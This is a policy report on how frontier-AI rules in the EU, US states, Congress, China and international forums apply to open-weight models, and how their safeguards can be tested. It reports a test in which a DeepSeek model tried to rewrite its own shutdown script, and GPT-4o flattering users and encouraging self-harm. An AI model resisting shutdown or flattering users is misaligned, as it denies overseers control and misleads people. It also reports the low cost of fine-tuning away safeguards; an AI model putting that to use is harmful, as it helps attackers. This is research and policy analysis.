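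Britain wants to go further through the G20, a forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the Compact would need national legislation behind it. The Compact's treatment of open weights is undecided. "Independent checks" could mean either a test of the published file or an audit of the developer's premises, and an open-weight project run by volunteers could pass only the first.

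### The Shanghai organization

China has built an institution of its own. On 16 July 2026, states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 initial signatories included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, but no member of the G7 or the EU, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Foreign Ministry statement in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry still described the organization as under preparation.

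Unlike the Accord and the Manchester Compact, WAICO has a treaty behind it. It is to help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine, according to the Russian site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. That list does not include certification, inspecting developers or licensing models. A Chinese open-weight developer therefore stands to gain foreign users from WAICO and has no reason, for now, to expect new obligations from it.

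### Formal standards and China's drafts

American and Chinese experts already work on the same texts in formal standards bodies. Both countries' national standards bodies belong to ISO and take part in the AI committee it runs with the IEC. But neither that committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, nor the European standard EN 18286 includes criteria for when a frontier model is too dangerous to publish.

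China's standards body is drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, while the country's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. The effect of these drafts will depend partly on whether China issues them as mandatory standards or as recommendations. Even a recommendation would influence the companies that publish the world's most popular open models, because they have to stay on good terms with Beijing.

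| Initiative | Force in December 2026 | Open-weight developers | Volunteer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with dates but no penalties | Inside if they signed | Outside |
| US testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Exempt when officials presented it in August | Exempt on the same terms |
| US-China talks | Political statements | Discussed, but under no duty | Under no duty |
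| Manchester Compact | A proposal for 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |
| WAICO | Founding agreement signed, body still forming | Only states are members | Only states are members |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 | Voluntary, though EN 18286 helps to show compliance with EU law | Can adopt them | Hard to adopt without an organization to manage |
| Chinese standards for open models | In draft | The intended subject | Unclear |

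### A regime without China

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of model downloads from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site, according to an article in The Wire China. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some investors began to doubt that the American lead in AI would last.

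A club of Western states could still license Meta or Google, but it would be regulating open-weight developers that already have lawyers and safety teams, and anyone who disliked its conditions could download a Chinese model instead. Many users outside the club would probably do so if the licensed models came out later or with more restrictions. In chips, by contrast, a few American and allied suppliers can refuse a customer and leave it with poor alternatives.

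### Inspection without trust

Arms control between rivals usually fails over verification, because each side has to let the other's inspectors in or take its word. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights largely avoid this problem. American and Chinese laboratories can download each other's models without permission and test whether they help with a cyberattack. A government that doubts the other's result can repeat the test.

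Loke and Casper also see common interests. Both governments have praised open models as a source of innovation, and a disaster involving one could turn the public in either country against all open models. Both have also begun to examine the risks. In 2025, China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to strengthen their assessments of security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group, without a treaty. If that went well, the group could draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps agree on capabilities that no developer should release, whether in open or closed models.

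The argument is strong for standards about what a model does but weaker for standards about how a company behaves, and the Accord's four layers are mostly the second kind. A file of weights does not show whether the developer had an internal safety team, and it is poor evidence of where the chips came from. Tests can also miss a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Each side can inspect the other's model freely only once the weights are public, when nobody can recall them. Catching a dangerous model before release would require a developer to hand unreleased weights to a foreign government, or the two governments to trust each other's tests. Either way, the advantage that Loke and Casper describe would be gone. Testing after release could still warn hospitals and banks about what attackers now have, and a developer whose last model failed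 in public might be more careful with the next.

### Open models as instruments of influence

Loke and Casper acknowledge that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. Each has strategic reasons to do so. Homeland Security News Wire explains that open weights give Beijing a way around American export controls and blacklists by encouraging innovation at home and spreading Chinese models abroad without an export license. Other countries then build on these models. Configuration files showed that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government money and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen.

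Officials in Washington have focused on how to compete. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished. Other officials have accused Chinese developers of theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips, and officials have complained that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones. The administration has at various times considered blacklisting Chinese developers, or requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

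A government that wants its models used everywhere will hesitate to accept a standard that delays them, and will like one that its rival's models fail. If an American test found Qwen unsafe, Beijing would suspect a trade measure, and Washington would suspect the same of a Chinese finding against Gemma. This account fits the two governments' conduct in 2026 better than the hopeful one. But influence also depends on reputation. Japanese and Singaporean developers would not keep building on a model known for helping criminals, so a supplier state has some interest in a test that foreigners believe. That interest might be enough to bring about shared test methods and warnings about incidents, but it is unlikely to bring about the licenses and trade restrictions that Trager and his co-authors propose.

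### Three outcomes for a project that can move

Suppose contributors in Germany, India and China have trained a capable model together and want to give it away. They could upload it to a host in almost any country and register a foundation abroad if they needed one, but they could not as easily move their homes or the businesses that might use the model.

If the United States, China and most other states shared a standard, it would hardly matter where a project was hosted. The project would have to pass the same test everywhere, and a model that had not passed could be distributed only through file-sharing networks or from the few states outside the regime. The standard would probably have to be narrow for both Washington and Beijing to accept it, perhaps covering only help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. That could suit open-weight projects, since one result would count in every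 market. But they would also face the greatest risk from a badly drafted standard. If it required publishers to keep control of every copy, it would end lawful open-weight release of models at the capability level it covered, and publishers would have no other large jurisdiction to release from.

*Two rival blocs.* Each side has the beginnings of a bloc, with WAICO on one side and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, on the other. Pax Silica had 24 members in June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Neither group has a standard for models yet. If they adopted competing ones, the three contributors would have to qualify twice or give up one bloc's businesses, and the Chinese contributor might need approval under Beijing's draft export controls. Models could still cross between the blocs, because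 a company could fine-tune one, rename it and offer it on the other side, much as DeepSeek V3 reached Japan inside Rakuten's model. Both blocs would also compete for the same undecided countries, which is a reason to keep their standards light.

*A loose set of national rules* is closest to the position in December 2026. The project can publish from wherever the law is least strict and ignore stricter states until somebody sells a product there, when the seller has to satisfy the local regulator. This suits the contributors, at least until there is an accident. Governments benefit less, because a state that tightens its rules on publication mainly drives publishers elsewhere, and its citizens can still download what they publish.

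The loose arrangement could improve without becoming a regime. If American and Chinese laboratories agreed on a few test methods and published their results, a hospital in Brazil could compare two open models before choosing one, wherever the developers had uploaded them. An open-source project would not need a license or a board committee, but a bad result would count against its model in every country where buyers read the tests.

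## Which open-weight models do today's frontier rules cover?

Today's frontier laws cover few open-weight models, mainly because their training-compute thresholds are high. California, New York and Illinois make no exception for open models, but their laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and by outside estimates no Chinese model had reached that threshold by October 2026. The EU's safety duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings in some of the biggest open releases. China has proposed requiring its developers to get a license before sending the weights of their largest models abroad.

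### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a US think tank's comparison of frontier laws, the basic level starts at 10²³ FLOP and the higher level at 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the basic level, a developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties for open-source models. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) lists two conditions for open-source treatment: a free and open license, and public disclosure of the model's technical components. Under Article 53, those components are the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The list does not include training data, so a model can count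 as open source under the AI Act while the G7's typology would call it only open-weight. The license condition is stricter, and Llama's license would probably fail it because it limits commercial use.

Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97 percent of Chinese open models have permissive licenses but only 12 percent disclose basic information about their training data. He takes this as a sign that most do not meet the legal definition of open source. The low disclosure rate looks more like a failure to publish the training summary, which the open-source waiver does not excuse.

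The waiver ends at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Anyone who publishes a model at that level must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, just as a closed developer must. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee that a developer avoids these duties. A separate test determines when someone who modifies another developer's model takes on duties of their own.

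The Act describes the higher duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Developers who sign it agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe enough or they cannot find qualified experts. They also agree to report incidents within set deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property.

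The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. EU legislators agreed earlier in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but not these duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a volunteer group with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. Collecting the fine from people outside Europe could be difficult.

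### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. An Nvidia H100 running at half speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Reaching the threshold would take 10,000 of them more than seven months, which few universities or volunteer groups could afford.

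The law puts some duties on anyone who trains a frontier model, although CSIS describes it as covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. When developers release such a model, they must publish a short report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact them. A model card, the description developers usually post beside the download, is enough if it contains these facts. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn about it.

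Companies above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in each release report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Under the law, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, just as selling access does. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. But the safety framework has to cover the security of only "unreleased" weights, so a company can publish its weights without breaching its security duty.

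The definition of an incident fits open models less well. It includes unauthorized modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open license normally authorizes modification. Misuse of a published model counts as an incident if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a user removes a model's refusals and uses it to help kill one person, the developer may well have no incident to report.

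Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and only from companies above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fines under the act, although their employees can sue over retaliation.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been much harder on open models than the current law because it required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. Open-weight developers objected that they cannot shut down other people's copies. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

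### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of deployment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, only large companies face fines, which in New York rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

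Two provisions matter for projects outside companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so volunteers who train a frontier model together could be its developer without forming an organization. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited universities in New York State, but only for academic research on AI. Foreign universities get no exemption, and even a New York university could have trouble claiming it for a model it offers to the general public.

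Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks each year whether the company has published its framework and reports, follows them and has adequate internal controls. An open-weight company can pass such an audit because it still controls its offices and records after releasing its weights.

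Illinois has the same fines as New York and also covers groups acting in concert. It has no exemption for universities or open source. Its definition of "deployment" excludes sharing a model mainly for research, development or evaluation, while California's and New York's exclusions mention only development and evaluation. The research exclusion might help a university that sends its weights to other laboratories, but probably not one that posts them publicly.

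### The FRONTIER Act

The closest thing to a national law in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

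| Developer | Financial test over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each release and report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, register and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

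The bill's spending test is better at covering open-weight companies than the states' revenue test. A company that gives its models away may earn little while spending billions from investors on training. The states would treat it as a small developer, but the bill probably wouldn't.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also the only one of these American texts to single out the release of weights. Under the bill, a "substantial modification" includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as "releasing a model weight," if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company sells access to a model for six months and then publishes the weights. Under the state laws, it could argue that the model is neither new nor modified, so its first report is enough. Under the bill, it would probably need to publish a new report.

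Any frontier developer, including a small one, could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, or the model's release, if a catastrophic risk were imminent. A developer that defied an order could owe $10 million a day. An order issued after a model's weights were published would come too late to recall them.

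As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties in the same areas. Trahan released a new summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

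A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, if an operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Most models that are free to download would earn too little to be covered, so their developers would avoid a duty they could not fulfill, but the bill would also leave out the models that are hardest to shut down.

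### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48, a draft list of 40 technologies that companies could no longer export, or could export only with a license. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains how it would treat large AI models. Developers would need a license to export the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture designs and methods for efficient training and use. A model would fall under the rule if it met any one of these tests:

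- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters
- "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten

The ranking test is very broad. The ranking could measure overall performance, a specialized skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and could come from well-known testing organizations or large industry platforms. The draft does not name a ranking, and rankings often disagree, so a developer might need a license because its model came ninth on one narrow leaderboard.

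ChinaTalk classes China's proposed controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, whereas the American and European laws concern the harm a model could do. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open weights or scientific literature. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that the ministry would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By contrast, Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two closed models, Mythos and Fable.

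The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, but the draft's registration rule applied from the first day. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry may add other cases.

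Whether posting a file on a public website counts as an export is less clear. An open license gives rights to everyone, including foreigners, so it might count as licensing abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. A ministry spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would be cleared immediately on filing, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

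If clearance is automatic, the license will amount to a register of large open releases. If officials can refuse or delay it, Beijing will be able to require permission before a developer publishes weights, a power that neither the EU nor the three American states have given themselves. The exemption for public technology gives Chinese companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final.

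### Four open models under these rules

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has over two trillion parameters, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its training compute is uncertain, but Epoch estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold and well below the American one.

The other three models are much smaller. Hugging Face, a mid-sized company, trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center trained the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Prime Intellect's contributors trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on one trillion tokens. The compute figures for these three are approximations, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

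| | Kimi K3 | SmolLM3 | Apertus 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Below 10²⁶ FLOP (outside estimate) | About 2 × 10²³ FLOP (calculated) | About 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated) | About 6 × 10²² FLOP (calculated) |
| EU AI Act | Full safety duties if above 10²⁵ FLOP or designated | Copyright policy and training summary, by August 2027 | Copyright policy and training summary | Below the basic level |
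| California's SB 53 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Announcement 48 (proposed) | Large enough, but already public | Outside, not a Chinese export | Outside, not a Chinese export | Outside, not a Chinese export |

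All four models are too small for the American laws to cover, and their openness makes no difference. In the EU, openness helps only modestly, by sparing Hugging Face and the Swiss universities some paperwork. Moonshot would lose this exemption if Kimi K3 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose that Hugging Face, the Swiss universities and the INTELLECT-1 contributors each trained a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released it in New York. All of them would have to publish a release report and report incidents. The Swiss universities could not use the exemption for New York's own universities, and the contributors would probably count as a group acting in concert. But none would face the RAISE Act's fines for failing to meet these requirements unless their revenue, together with that of any affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act they could owe $1 million a day for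 the same failure, although a loose group of volunteers might dispute that the bill applied to it, because the bill uses the word "entity" where New York's law uses "person".

### Compute, parameters and rankings

Kimi K3 can meet the Chinese size test and miss the American one because of how developers build such models. Compute-scarce laboratories often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. Training compute depends on the active ones:

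6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.75 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

So Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. For this reason, ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better measure of the Chinese frontier. Epoch counted only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that had crossed two trillion parameters, but several other companies had models near or above one trillion and could cross with their next release. They could also choose to stay just below two trillion, since developers decide how many parameters a model has.

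From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders cannot easily verify the figure. Cerqueira Da Costa worries that a developer can simply claim a figure below the EU's threshold and regulators cannot check it. He overstates the problem, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but the problem is real when a developer does not cooperate. Parameters are easier to verify because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count them. A top-ten ranking is also public, but a developer learns of it only after the model is finished.

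None of the fixed thresholds deals well with a small model that turns out to be dangerous. Newsom cited this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks but left the matter to future legislation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, probably in response to DeepSeek-R1, would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but New York dropped that provision. A pending bill in Michigan would cover models costing over $5 million if their developer had spent $100 million on models in the past year. This would include cheaper models from well-funded laboratories while exempting most universities and volunteers.

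The EU's power to designate individual models is the most flexible approach, though it leaves small developers less certain whether the rules cover them. The FRONTIER Act is less flexible because it would let officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, within about two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model using roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would cover the first model but not the equally capable second one, and officials could not correct this without a new act of Congress.

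## Should open-weight models meet the same standards as closed ones, and could they?

Open-weight developers can meet the duties that a frontier standard sets before release, such as testing. After release, they can meet some duties only in part and others not at all, because the model also runs on computers they do not control. A regime can excuse them from those duties or require more before release to compensate. How much more it can reasonably require depends on what the model could do for someone who has altered it.

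### The duties one by one

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer before release | Open-weight developer after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can repeat tests at any time | Can do it, but has to test altered versions too | Can go on testing, but cannot act on the copies |
| Safeguards | Refusals, plus filters on requests and answers | Can build safeguards into the weights | Users can switch off filters and train away refusals |
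| Monitoring | Sees requests and accounts | Only during a trial on its own servers | Only on its own service, if it runs one |
| Incident reporting | Can report what its logs show | Can report what a trial shows | Can report only what it hears about |
| Correction | Can replace the model for everyone | Can fix faults and delay release | Can publish a better version that nobody has to install |
| Withdrawal | Can switch the model off | Can cancel the release | Can delete its own download page |

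Open and closed developers can both test their models before release, but they need different tests. A closed developer can test its model together with the filters around it, because customers can only use the two together. Testing an open model as published shows only how it behaves for people who don't modify it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, therefore want evaluators to test open models after tampering, meaning changes that remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. Tests also have to allow for later improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools users connect to the model, so a reassuring result may be out of date a year later. If that happens with a closed model, its developer can test again and tighten the filters.

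In a recent test, the evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download a model do not get the provider's filters and have to add their own.

Incident reporting depends on monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The publisher of an open model could have the same duty to report such a case but would rarely learn of it.

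Two OpenAI releases show why open-weight models are harder to correct or withdraw than closed ones. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

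A staged release temporarily gives an open-weight developer some of the control that a closed developer has. The developer can first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people use it, fix problems and publish the weights later. It can also let outsiders fine-tune the model there to see what they try to make it do. Staged release is probably the most useful thing a standard could require of open-weight companies, but criminals can wait until the weights are published. Volunteer developers may also lack the money to run a trial service.

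### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other open and closed models. Few attackers could match OpenAI's skill or equipment, so the result was a fair estimate of the worst case at the time.

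OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability, a danger level in the company's own safety framework. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods did not bring the model to that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to the biological abilities of open models. It decided the release would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous.

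Outsiders reviewed the method but did not make the decision. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of those six called for more checks on a test about laboratory protocols. The "High" classification depended heavily on this test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which performance had stayed below the baseline.

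Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged the release of gpt-oss by its own framework and without external oversight. This is slightly harsh, since OpenAI did invite reviewers, though they could only advise. Özcan and her co-authors also note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's evaluations therefore gave people a good deal of information about gpt-oss but did little to limit what they could download.

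### What developers do in 2026

Most developers have not followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook risks particular to open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compares them with what developers did for 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family fulfilled the approaches labeled PE1–4, and most fulfilled none.

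The exception is probably gpt-oss. Stephen Casper, who worked on the RAND study, and other colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They suggest such tests are rare because evaluators have no agreed procedure, results vary with the kind of tampering and the settings used, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A developer who tests thoroughly may therefore publish worse-looking results than one who tries a single weak attack. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished results are little help to regulators or buyers.

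Two companies have since described more formal procedures. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) just after releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It plans to release models in stages, help defenders prepare, and choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Its release decisions therefore depend partly on other people's defenses, which a test of the model cannot measure.

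DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company will approve its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, so a model that is safe enough to run on DeepSeek's servers will not automatically qualify for release. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open model available at the time and with leading closed ones. Separate approval is an improvement because hosted models and downloadable weights carry different risks. But DeepSeek still approves its own models, and the policy is too new to have stopped a release.

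### Making safeguards last

Published tests have repeatedly shown that the safeguards of open models can be removed quickly and at little cost. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, instead of teaching a finished model not to use it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then identified the harmless ones to keep. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with safeguards added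 after training.

However, overcoming that resistance costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to use it. The paper's own experiments use protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text and which developers usually publish with open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Undoing this cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. By the formula for training compute, that took less than half a percent of the compute used in the original training.

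Newer methods withstand more fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered text on the unwanted subject out of the training data and also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting such text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted subject. An attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone to bring their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, back to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting medical text. The ratio was only 3 for their smallest model, so the method may work better still at larger sizes.

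A factor of 20 can still mean little work. The attack on the largest model used about 2.1 million tokens, or a ten-thousandth of the original training. A single H100 running at half speed could do the required computation in under 30 seconds. If the ratio kept growing with model size up to frontier scale, undoing the safeguard might take a lot of computation, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

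*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which adds small modules to the network and channels what it learns about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics into separate ones. Deleting a module removes most of that knowledge. A company could sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish a version without the virology module, at a fraction of the cost of training two models. In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, the deletions withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and the researchers expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the knowledge.

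All these methods limit what a model knows, but a model that learned nothing about a subject can still use a textbook that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found no defense that withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Some dangerous knowledge is also useful, and Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computers from knowledge of how to defend them, since both take the same skills. So the methods are furthest along in biology and least developed in cybersecurity, where open models are already close behind closed ones.

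### The case for equal standards

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that holds, a rule that binds only closed models keeps a new hacking ability away from criminals for about half a year, which defenders can use to fix software. After that, closed developers are still filtering requests that anyone can make to a downloaded model without a filter. The regime is then about as strict as its rule for the least regulated capable model. Mark MacCarthy argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) against exempting open models from the American testing program.

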